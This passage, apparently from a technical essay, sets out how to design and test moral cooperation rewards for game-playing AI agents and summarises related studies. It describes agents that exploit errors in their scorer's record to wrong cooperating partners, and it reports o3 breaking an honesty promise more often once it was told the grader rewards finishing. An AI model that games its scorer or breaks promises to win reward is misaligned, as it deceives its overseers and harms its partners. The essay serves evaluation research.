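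The two experiments differ in more than repetition, but the repeated game is closer to the situation of an agent that keeps the same partner. Its results suggest that a designer who can find out what a partner intended should use that information, and fall back on payoffs only when it is missing. The same may hold for choosing partners. *To Punish or to Leave*, which adapted the dice game, predicted that people would punish according to both intention and result but choose partners by intention alone, since intentions are a better guide to what someone will do next.

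Under an outcome-based rule, an agent can also earn permission to defect by letting joint tasks fail, which lowers its average payoff. With the combined reward, the agent usually loses more this way than it gains. But an agent trained on the moral term alone has no reason to keep its payoff up.

### Cooperating with everyone

The kindness reward avoids all these errors because it gives the agent a bonus for cooperating with any partner. Sensor readings, estimates and rumours about the partner don't affect this bonus. When the bonus is three points and defecting gains the agent one point, the agent always cooperates under the combined reward.

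An agent that always cooperates gets 0 points a round against a partner that always defects, instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. The partner gets 4 instead of 1, so their total payoff rises. The agent can lose more with a partner that adapts. Such a partner learns to defect, because it gets 4 by defecting against an unconditional cooperator and only 3 by cooperating. If it would have cooperated with an agent that retaliates, the unconditional cooperator gets 0 points a round instead of 3.

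People may adapt in this way too. A review of more than 90 experiments, described in *The art of compensation*, found that people behave more selfishly towards computerised players and try to exploit them. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that people cooperate less with agents they know to be artificial, but not in every country. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, an experiment with 1,152 people, language models played selfish, cooperative or fair characters. Only the fair ones, which sometimes broke their promises to cooperate, got as much cooperation as human players did.

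However, *SODE* (2026) cites evidence that a few players who keep cooperating even when others defect can stop cooperation from collapsing near the end of a repeated game. Whether these players sustain cooperation or are exploited probably depends on how many of the others would cooperate if they expected cooperation in return.

Unconditional kindness therefore suits an agent best when the partner's behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's, or when the possible losses are small and wronging a cooperator would be much worse. It may also suit an agent meant to benefit its partner, such as a household robot working for its owner. Under the combined reward, an unconditionally kind agent loses only the value of looking at the partner, which is zero with the usual cooperator and 0.35 points a round with a partner that cooperates half the time.

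Rewarding an agent for being generous regardless of what others do is a bad choice for a system that will run in many copies among strangers, since anyone who discovers the rule can exploit every copy. The gains from exploitation also help defectors spread, and those defectors may then harm agents that never agreed to be generous.

### Capping the losses

If a partner might defect persistently, the designer can limit how much the agent gives away. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent a budget of points it is willing to risk. The budget grows when the agent earns more than it could guarantee by defecting, and shrinks when it earns less. The agent cooperates more readily when the budget is larger.

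They trained agents for a Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs are those used here divided by four. Multiplied back, the average payoffs per round over 100 rounds were:

| Agent | With a copy of itself | Against a constant defector | The defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expects cooperation to be returned | 2.21 | 0.40 | 2.81 |
| Budget starts at zero | 1.36 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
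| Budget starts at its maximum | 1.81 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

The trusting agent, which expected others to return its cooperation, still cooperated in about 60% of rounds against an opponent that always defected. Both agents with budgets lost almost nothing to that opponent. Starting with a full budget made them cooperate more with each other, though still less than the trusting agents did. Roman and colleagues show that, in theory, even a small initial budget can grow quickly enough to allow almost full cooperation in a long game.

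The kindness reward can include a cap on the agent's losses, tracked with a running balance. Each round, the scorer adds the agent's payoff minus the mutual-defection payoff of 1, and it stops giving the bonus once the balance falls to −10. Against a constant defector, an agent that keeps cooperating reaches that point in about ten rounds. With a cooperator, the balance rises by two points a round on average, so at the same noise level as before, the chance that it ever falls to −10 is at most 1.2%. If the cap is five points instead of ten, that upper bound rises to 11%.

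This cap doesn't stop a partner that takes more than its share but leaves the agent better off than mutual defection would. Roman and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method. A partner that defects in 60% of rounds gets 3.6 points a round while the agent averages 1.2, so the balance keeps rising. A stricter designer can subtract 2 each round instead of 1 and set the cap at 20. A constant defector still lasts about ten rounds and the risk to a cooperator is still at most 1.2%, but a partner that defects more than a third of the time now eventually reaches the cap.

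The balance also needs an upper limit, or a partner could cooperate for 100 rounds and then exploit the agent for the next 200. Roman and colleagues limit their budget to the largest difference between two payoffs in a round. With any limit, a long enough run of bad luck will end the agent's cooperation with even the most reliable partner, so the designer should give the agent a way to start again.

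## Testing whether a trained agent keeps the rule

A good training score doesn't show that an agent keeps the cooperator rule. If the scorer uses the agent's own record of its partner's moves, the agent can wrong a partner who usually cooperates in 9% of rounds without losing points. To find out whether the agent keeps the rule, a tester needs the partner's true moves and has to change the test conditions one at a time.

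### Keeping a log the agent can't see

For each round, the log should record the partner's intended move, its actual move, the signal the agent received, the entry the scorer used, the agent's own move, and any belief the agent reports. Neither the agent nor the program that computes its reward may read the log. In a simulator, logging this takes a few lines of code. After deployment, people have to check a random sample of rounds instead, and the agent must not be able to predict which ones.

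The tester should then check whether the other agent's true actions are leaking to the trained agent. Half of the defections the agent sees from the usual cooperator are misreadings, and it should have no way to tell which, so it should defect equally often after real and misread defections. If it defects after 90% of the real ones and only 20% of the misread ones, it is using other information to tell them apart, most likely its exact payoff. The later tests would then overstate how well the agent will do in use.

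### Counting violations twice

The tester should report recorded and true violations separately, because the difference between them shows what is going wrong. If there are more true violations than recorded ones, the agent is benefiting from errors in the record. If there are more recorded ones, the scorer is penalising conduct that the rule allows.

Each count also needs a suitable denominator. An agent that defects after every "defected" signal commits 90 true violations in 1,000 rounds with the usual cooperator. That is 9% of rounds, 10% of the partner's cooperative moves and 50% of the agent's defections. With a partner that cooperates half the time, the three figures are 5%, 10% and 10%. Only the share of the partner's cooperative moves stays the same, so it is the best figure for comparing tests with different partners.

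An agent that always cooperates will pass any test that counts only violations, so the tester should also count how often the agent defects after another agent has actually defected. The designer can then decide whether that number is acceptable.

### Changing the errors and the gaps

An agent may have learned the quirks of one sensor instead of the rule. The tester should check for this by trying error rates and shares of missing observations well outside the training range. The table shows true violations as a percentage of rounds with the usual cooperator. Both agents learned from their own records and defect after every "defected" signal, but their scorers used different defaults for unseen moves.

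| Moves misread, of those seen | Moves unseen | Default "no penalty" | Default "assume cooperation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 30% | 33.3 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 60% | 57.6 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 0% | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 20% | 30% | 39.6 | 12.6 |
| 20% | 60% | 61.2 | 7.2 |

Recorded violations are zero in every row. If true violations rise with the error rate but recorded violations do not, the agent is treating its record as the truth. An agent that had learned from the partner's true moves at an error rate of 0.1 would commit no violations in any row, because it would always cooperate with this partner.

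It helps to run each test twice, once telling the agent the new error rate and once not. An agent that weighs evidence should respond to the stated rate. When its partner is the usual cooperator, defecting after an observed defection becomes worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 5%. At 1%, eleven in twelve observed defections are real. An agent that is told the 1% rate and still forgives every observed defection is either ignoring the rate or cooperating unconditionally.

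The tester should use small steps between error rates, because conduct can change abruptly. In the experiment by Mahadew and Shock, cooperation between two belief-based agents collapsed between error rates of 0.10 and 0.15, so a test at 0.10 alone would have missed it. Results at intermediate rates also varied widely, because the agents kept cooperating in some runs but not in others. The tester should report each run separately, since an average describes neither kind.

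The last two columns of the table come from changing only the default for missing data. A tester with access to the training code can train a second copy of the agent with a different default. If the two copies treat partners whose moves they can't see differently, they have learned the default and not the rule. A tester who has only the finished agent can instead change how a missing move is shown, for example as an empty entry, the word "unknown" or the partner's last known move. An agent that defects after an empty entry but cooperates after "unknown" has learned something about the data format.

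A partner with no history differs from a partner whose last move nobody saw, and language models may not treat either as neutral. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, models cooperated more with agents that had no history yet than with agents that had cooperated in the last round.

### Offering a look and a choice of partner

Next, the tester gives the agent the option of seeing its partner's last move, with no penalty for looking. This detects an agent that avoids information because of what it might then have to do. The partner should cooperate about half the time, because an agent scored on the true moves gains nothing by checking a partner it already expects to cooperate.

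An agent may also decline to look because it is indifferent or has never learned what looking does. Agents that learn by trial and error therefore need some practice with looking before the test. The tester can then run two versions of the test, one in which what the agent sees enters the record that determines the penalty and one in which it doesn't. If the agent looks only when what it sees stays out of the record, the penalty is discouraging it from looking.

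Letting the agent choose its partner can expose a similar problem. Suppose two partners both cooperate nine times in ten, but the agent sees one of them perfectly and misreads the other one time in ten. An agent scored on its own record gains 0.10 points a round by defecting against the partner it sees perfectly and 0.18 by defecting against the other, so it learns to prefer the partner it misreads. An agent scored on the true moves gains 0.10 with the first partner and nothing with the second, because it never finds defecting against the second worthwhile. A preference for the partner it misreads is therefore a warning sign, even before the agent has wronged anyone.

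The tester should also let the agent choose a partner from a steady cooperator and a habitual defector. Agents trained on the cooperator rule alone may choose the defector, as they did in the partner-choice experiment with 16 agents.

### Checking beliefs

If the agent reports a belief b that its partner cooperated, the tester can group rounds by b and count how often the partner did cooperate. When b is about 0.1, the partner should have cooperated in about one round in ten. If it cooperated in half of those rounds, the belief is too low.

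This check needs to cover the rounds after "defected" signals separately. Suppose training has pushed b from 0.5 down to 0.1 after those signals and left it at 0.99 after the others. Over all rounds with the usual cooperator, the average belief is 0.83, seven points below the partner's actual cooperation rate of 90%. That gap might seem small, but after "defected" signals the belief is 40 points too low.

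An outdated prior could also make b too low. To tell whether the prior or the reward is responsible, the tester can ask the agent for b about a partner it only watches, where a low belief brings no reward. An outdated prior should distort both beliefs. If only the belief about the agent's own partner is too low, reward is the likelier cause.

An agent can pass a calibration test of its beliefs and still behave badly. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) measured a language model's belief about its opponent after each sentence of its reasoning. In one example game, against an opponent that always cooperated, the model's probability of defecting rose sharply once it settled on the correct description of the opponent.

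### Fixed partners and copies

The example came from the 14th round of a 30-round game, so a test with only a few rounds might miss this kind of exploitation. The tester should run long games against several partners with fixed strategies, since each partner can expose a different fault. A partner that always cooperates shows whether the agent exploits it once that seems safe. A partner that always defects shows how much the agent gives away. A tit-for-tat partner can expose feuds, and one that alternates between cooperating and defecting can expose loopholes in a rule about forgiveness.

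Good results against fixed partners don't necessarily carry over to games between copies of the agent, where each copy's mistakes change what the other does. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the same persona in a plain format and a descriptive one. In ten-round games between two copies, cooperation was 98% with the plain format and 23% with the descriptive one. Against four fixed opponents, the same change shifted cooperation by only 27 points on average. The effect was also larger between copies for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but slightly smaller for DeepSeek-V3.2.

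A tester should repeat the games between copies of the agent with several wordings. If cooperation starts high and falls over the rounds, the agents are probably retaliating against each other's errors. If cooperation depends mainly on the wording, the training hasn't produced a stable rule.

The last game should be a single round with a new partner that has just cooperated with someone else, because in a long game an agent may cooperate only because its partner could retaliate. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) reports a similar test of language models that had spent ten rounds in groups. Models from highly cooperative groups invested no more generously in a later one-shot game than models from ordinary groups. Which model was used predicted behavior better than the model's experience did.

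### How much a clean result proves

Suppose auditors check n rounds and find no violations. If the true violation rate is r and the rounds are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. This is 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is therefore about 3/n. After 300 clean rounds the rate could still be 1%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean rounds.

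Only rounds in which the failure could have occurred should count towards n. In 1,000 rounds with the usual cooperator, the agent misreads about 90 cooperative moves. Even if it never wrongs the partner after those misreadings, its true failure rate could be up to 3.3% per misreading. Rounds from one long game also provide less evidence than the same number of separate games, because a feud, or the absence of one, carries over from round to round.

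### What experiments have tested so far

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on a moral reward and then misreported its partner's moves to it. Mahadew and Shock varied such errors, but their agents pursued only game payoffs. Studies of moral rewards have mostly tested whether an agent learns a rule and whether it applies the rule elsewhere.

In their 2025 experiment, Tennant and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against tit for tat or another language model. They trained separate copies on the game payoff, the cooperator rule, the total payoff, or the game payoff combined with the cooperator rule. They trained some copies on the game payoff first and then switched to a moral reward, to see whether these copies could unlearn a selfish strategy.

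The model followed the trained rule close to 100% of the time. Some of the moral strategies carried over to four other matrix games: Stag Hunt, Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, and Defective Coordination. But the model failed when the action labels were swapped, which suggests that it had partly learned to prefer a label.

Every prompt stated the partner's last move correctly, and the reward used the same move, so recorded violations always matched true ones. The tests were also fairly small, with about 250 decisions per game. Against an opponent that moves at random, only about 125 of those would follow a cooperative move, so even with no recorded violations, the true violation rate could be as high as 2.4%.

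An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, argue that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the model had generalised. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on written moral dilemmas with two options each and tested it on dilemmas it hadn't seen. On a scale from 0 to 1, its agreement with utilitarian choices rose by 0.757 and its agreement with duty-based choices by 0.450. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, supplied the choices counted as correct. Their experiment is a better test of whether a principle carries over to new situations, but it doesn't test what a model does when it isn't sure what another agent has done.

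*Pedagogical Games* (ICML 2026) tested transfer to tasks less similar to the training. After training only on numerical games with no moral language, a model took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only when the training used repeated public goods games, not pairwise reciprocity games, and the games' complexity suited the model's ability.

That result is discouraging for a designer who hopes to teach general good conduct through the cooperator rule, which is a rule about pairwise reciprocity. But it doesn't show that hidden moves were the reason, because a public goods game differs from a two-player game in several ways, including how many agents a selfish act harms. Training on games also doesn't always help. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) found that a curriculum of progressively harder games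 lowered agents' payoffs by 27.4% in a public goods game with punishment.

### When the rule is hidden but the moves are visible

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite problem, in which agents see every act but don't know the rule. A newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café, where six to ten agents in total follow an arbitrary norm about, for example, which door to use or how to queue. A red cross marks anyone who breaks the norm. After 200 steps of learning, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without breaking it.

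| Newcomer | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |

The last row distinguishes an agent that doesn't know the norm from one that knows it but doesn't follow it. A tester can use the same control for the cooperator rule by giving the agent its partner's true last move. If the violations stop, the agent was failing to handle noise. If they continue, the agent breaks the rule even when it knows what its partner did.

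The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and hardly at all from watching others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a wrong belief about the norm while other agents acted contrary to it 173 times without penalty, and revised it only after being penalised itself. An agent this slow to learn from watching might also keep an outdated estimate of how often its partner cooperates, so a calibration test should include a partner whose cooperation rate changes partway through.

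Li and colleagues also trained a small model on related tasks. Its success on norms it hadn't seen rose from zero to 13.7% at best, but it still learned little from others' behavior. All the sanctions in NormGym were public, immediate and correct, and they list noisy feedback as future work.

### Whether the agent serves the rule or the scorer

An agent that follows the rule behaves the same as one that tries to satisfy its grader, the program that scores its work, as long as the grader rewards keeping the rule. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell the two apart by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents that make opposite claims about what the grader rewards. If the copies then behave differently, the model is sensitive to what it believes the grader rewards. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt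 would work less well, because the model might not believe it or might recognise that it is being tested.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty |
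|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also sided more with the grader across 14 coding evaluations, although the trend was stronger in some than in others. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues found that training gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

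The gap between the copies is more informative than either rate alone. Both early copies broke the promise less often than the same version had before it read any documents, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty. The results also concern large models that can reason about how people score them. A small network that has only played a matrix game has no beliefs about scoring to change, though it can still learn to exploit errors in its record.

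A tester could take two copies of a language model trained on the cooperator rule and teach one that scoring uses the partner's true moves and the other that it uses only the record. Both copies are then shown that their partner cooperated, although the record lists a defection. If the model follows the rule, both copies will cooperate, but if it aims only for a high score, only the copy taught that scoring uses the record will defect.
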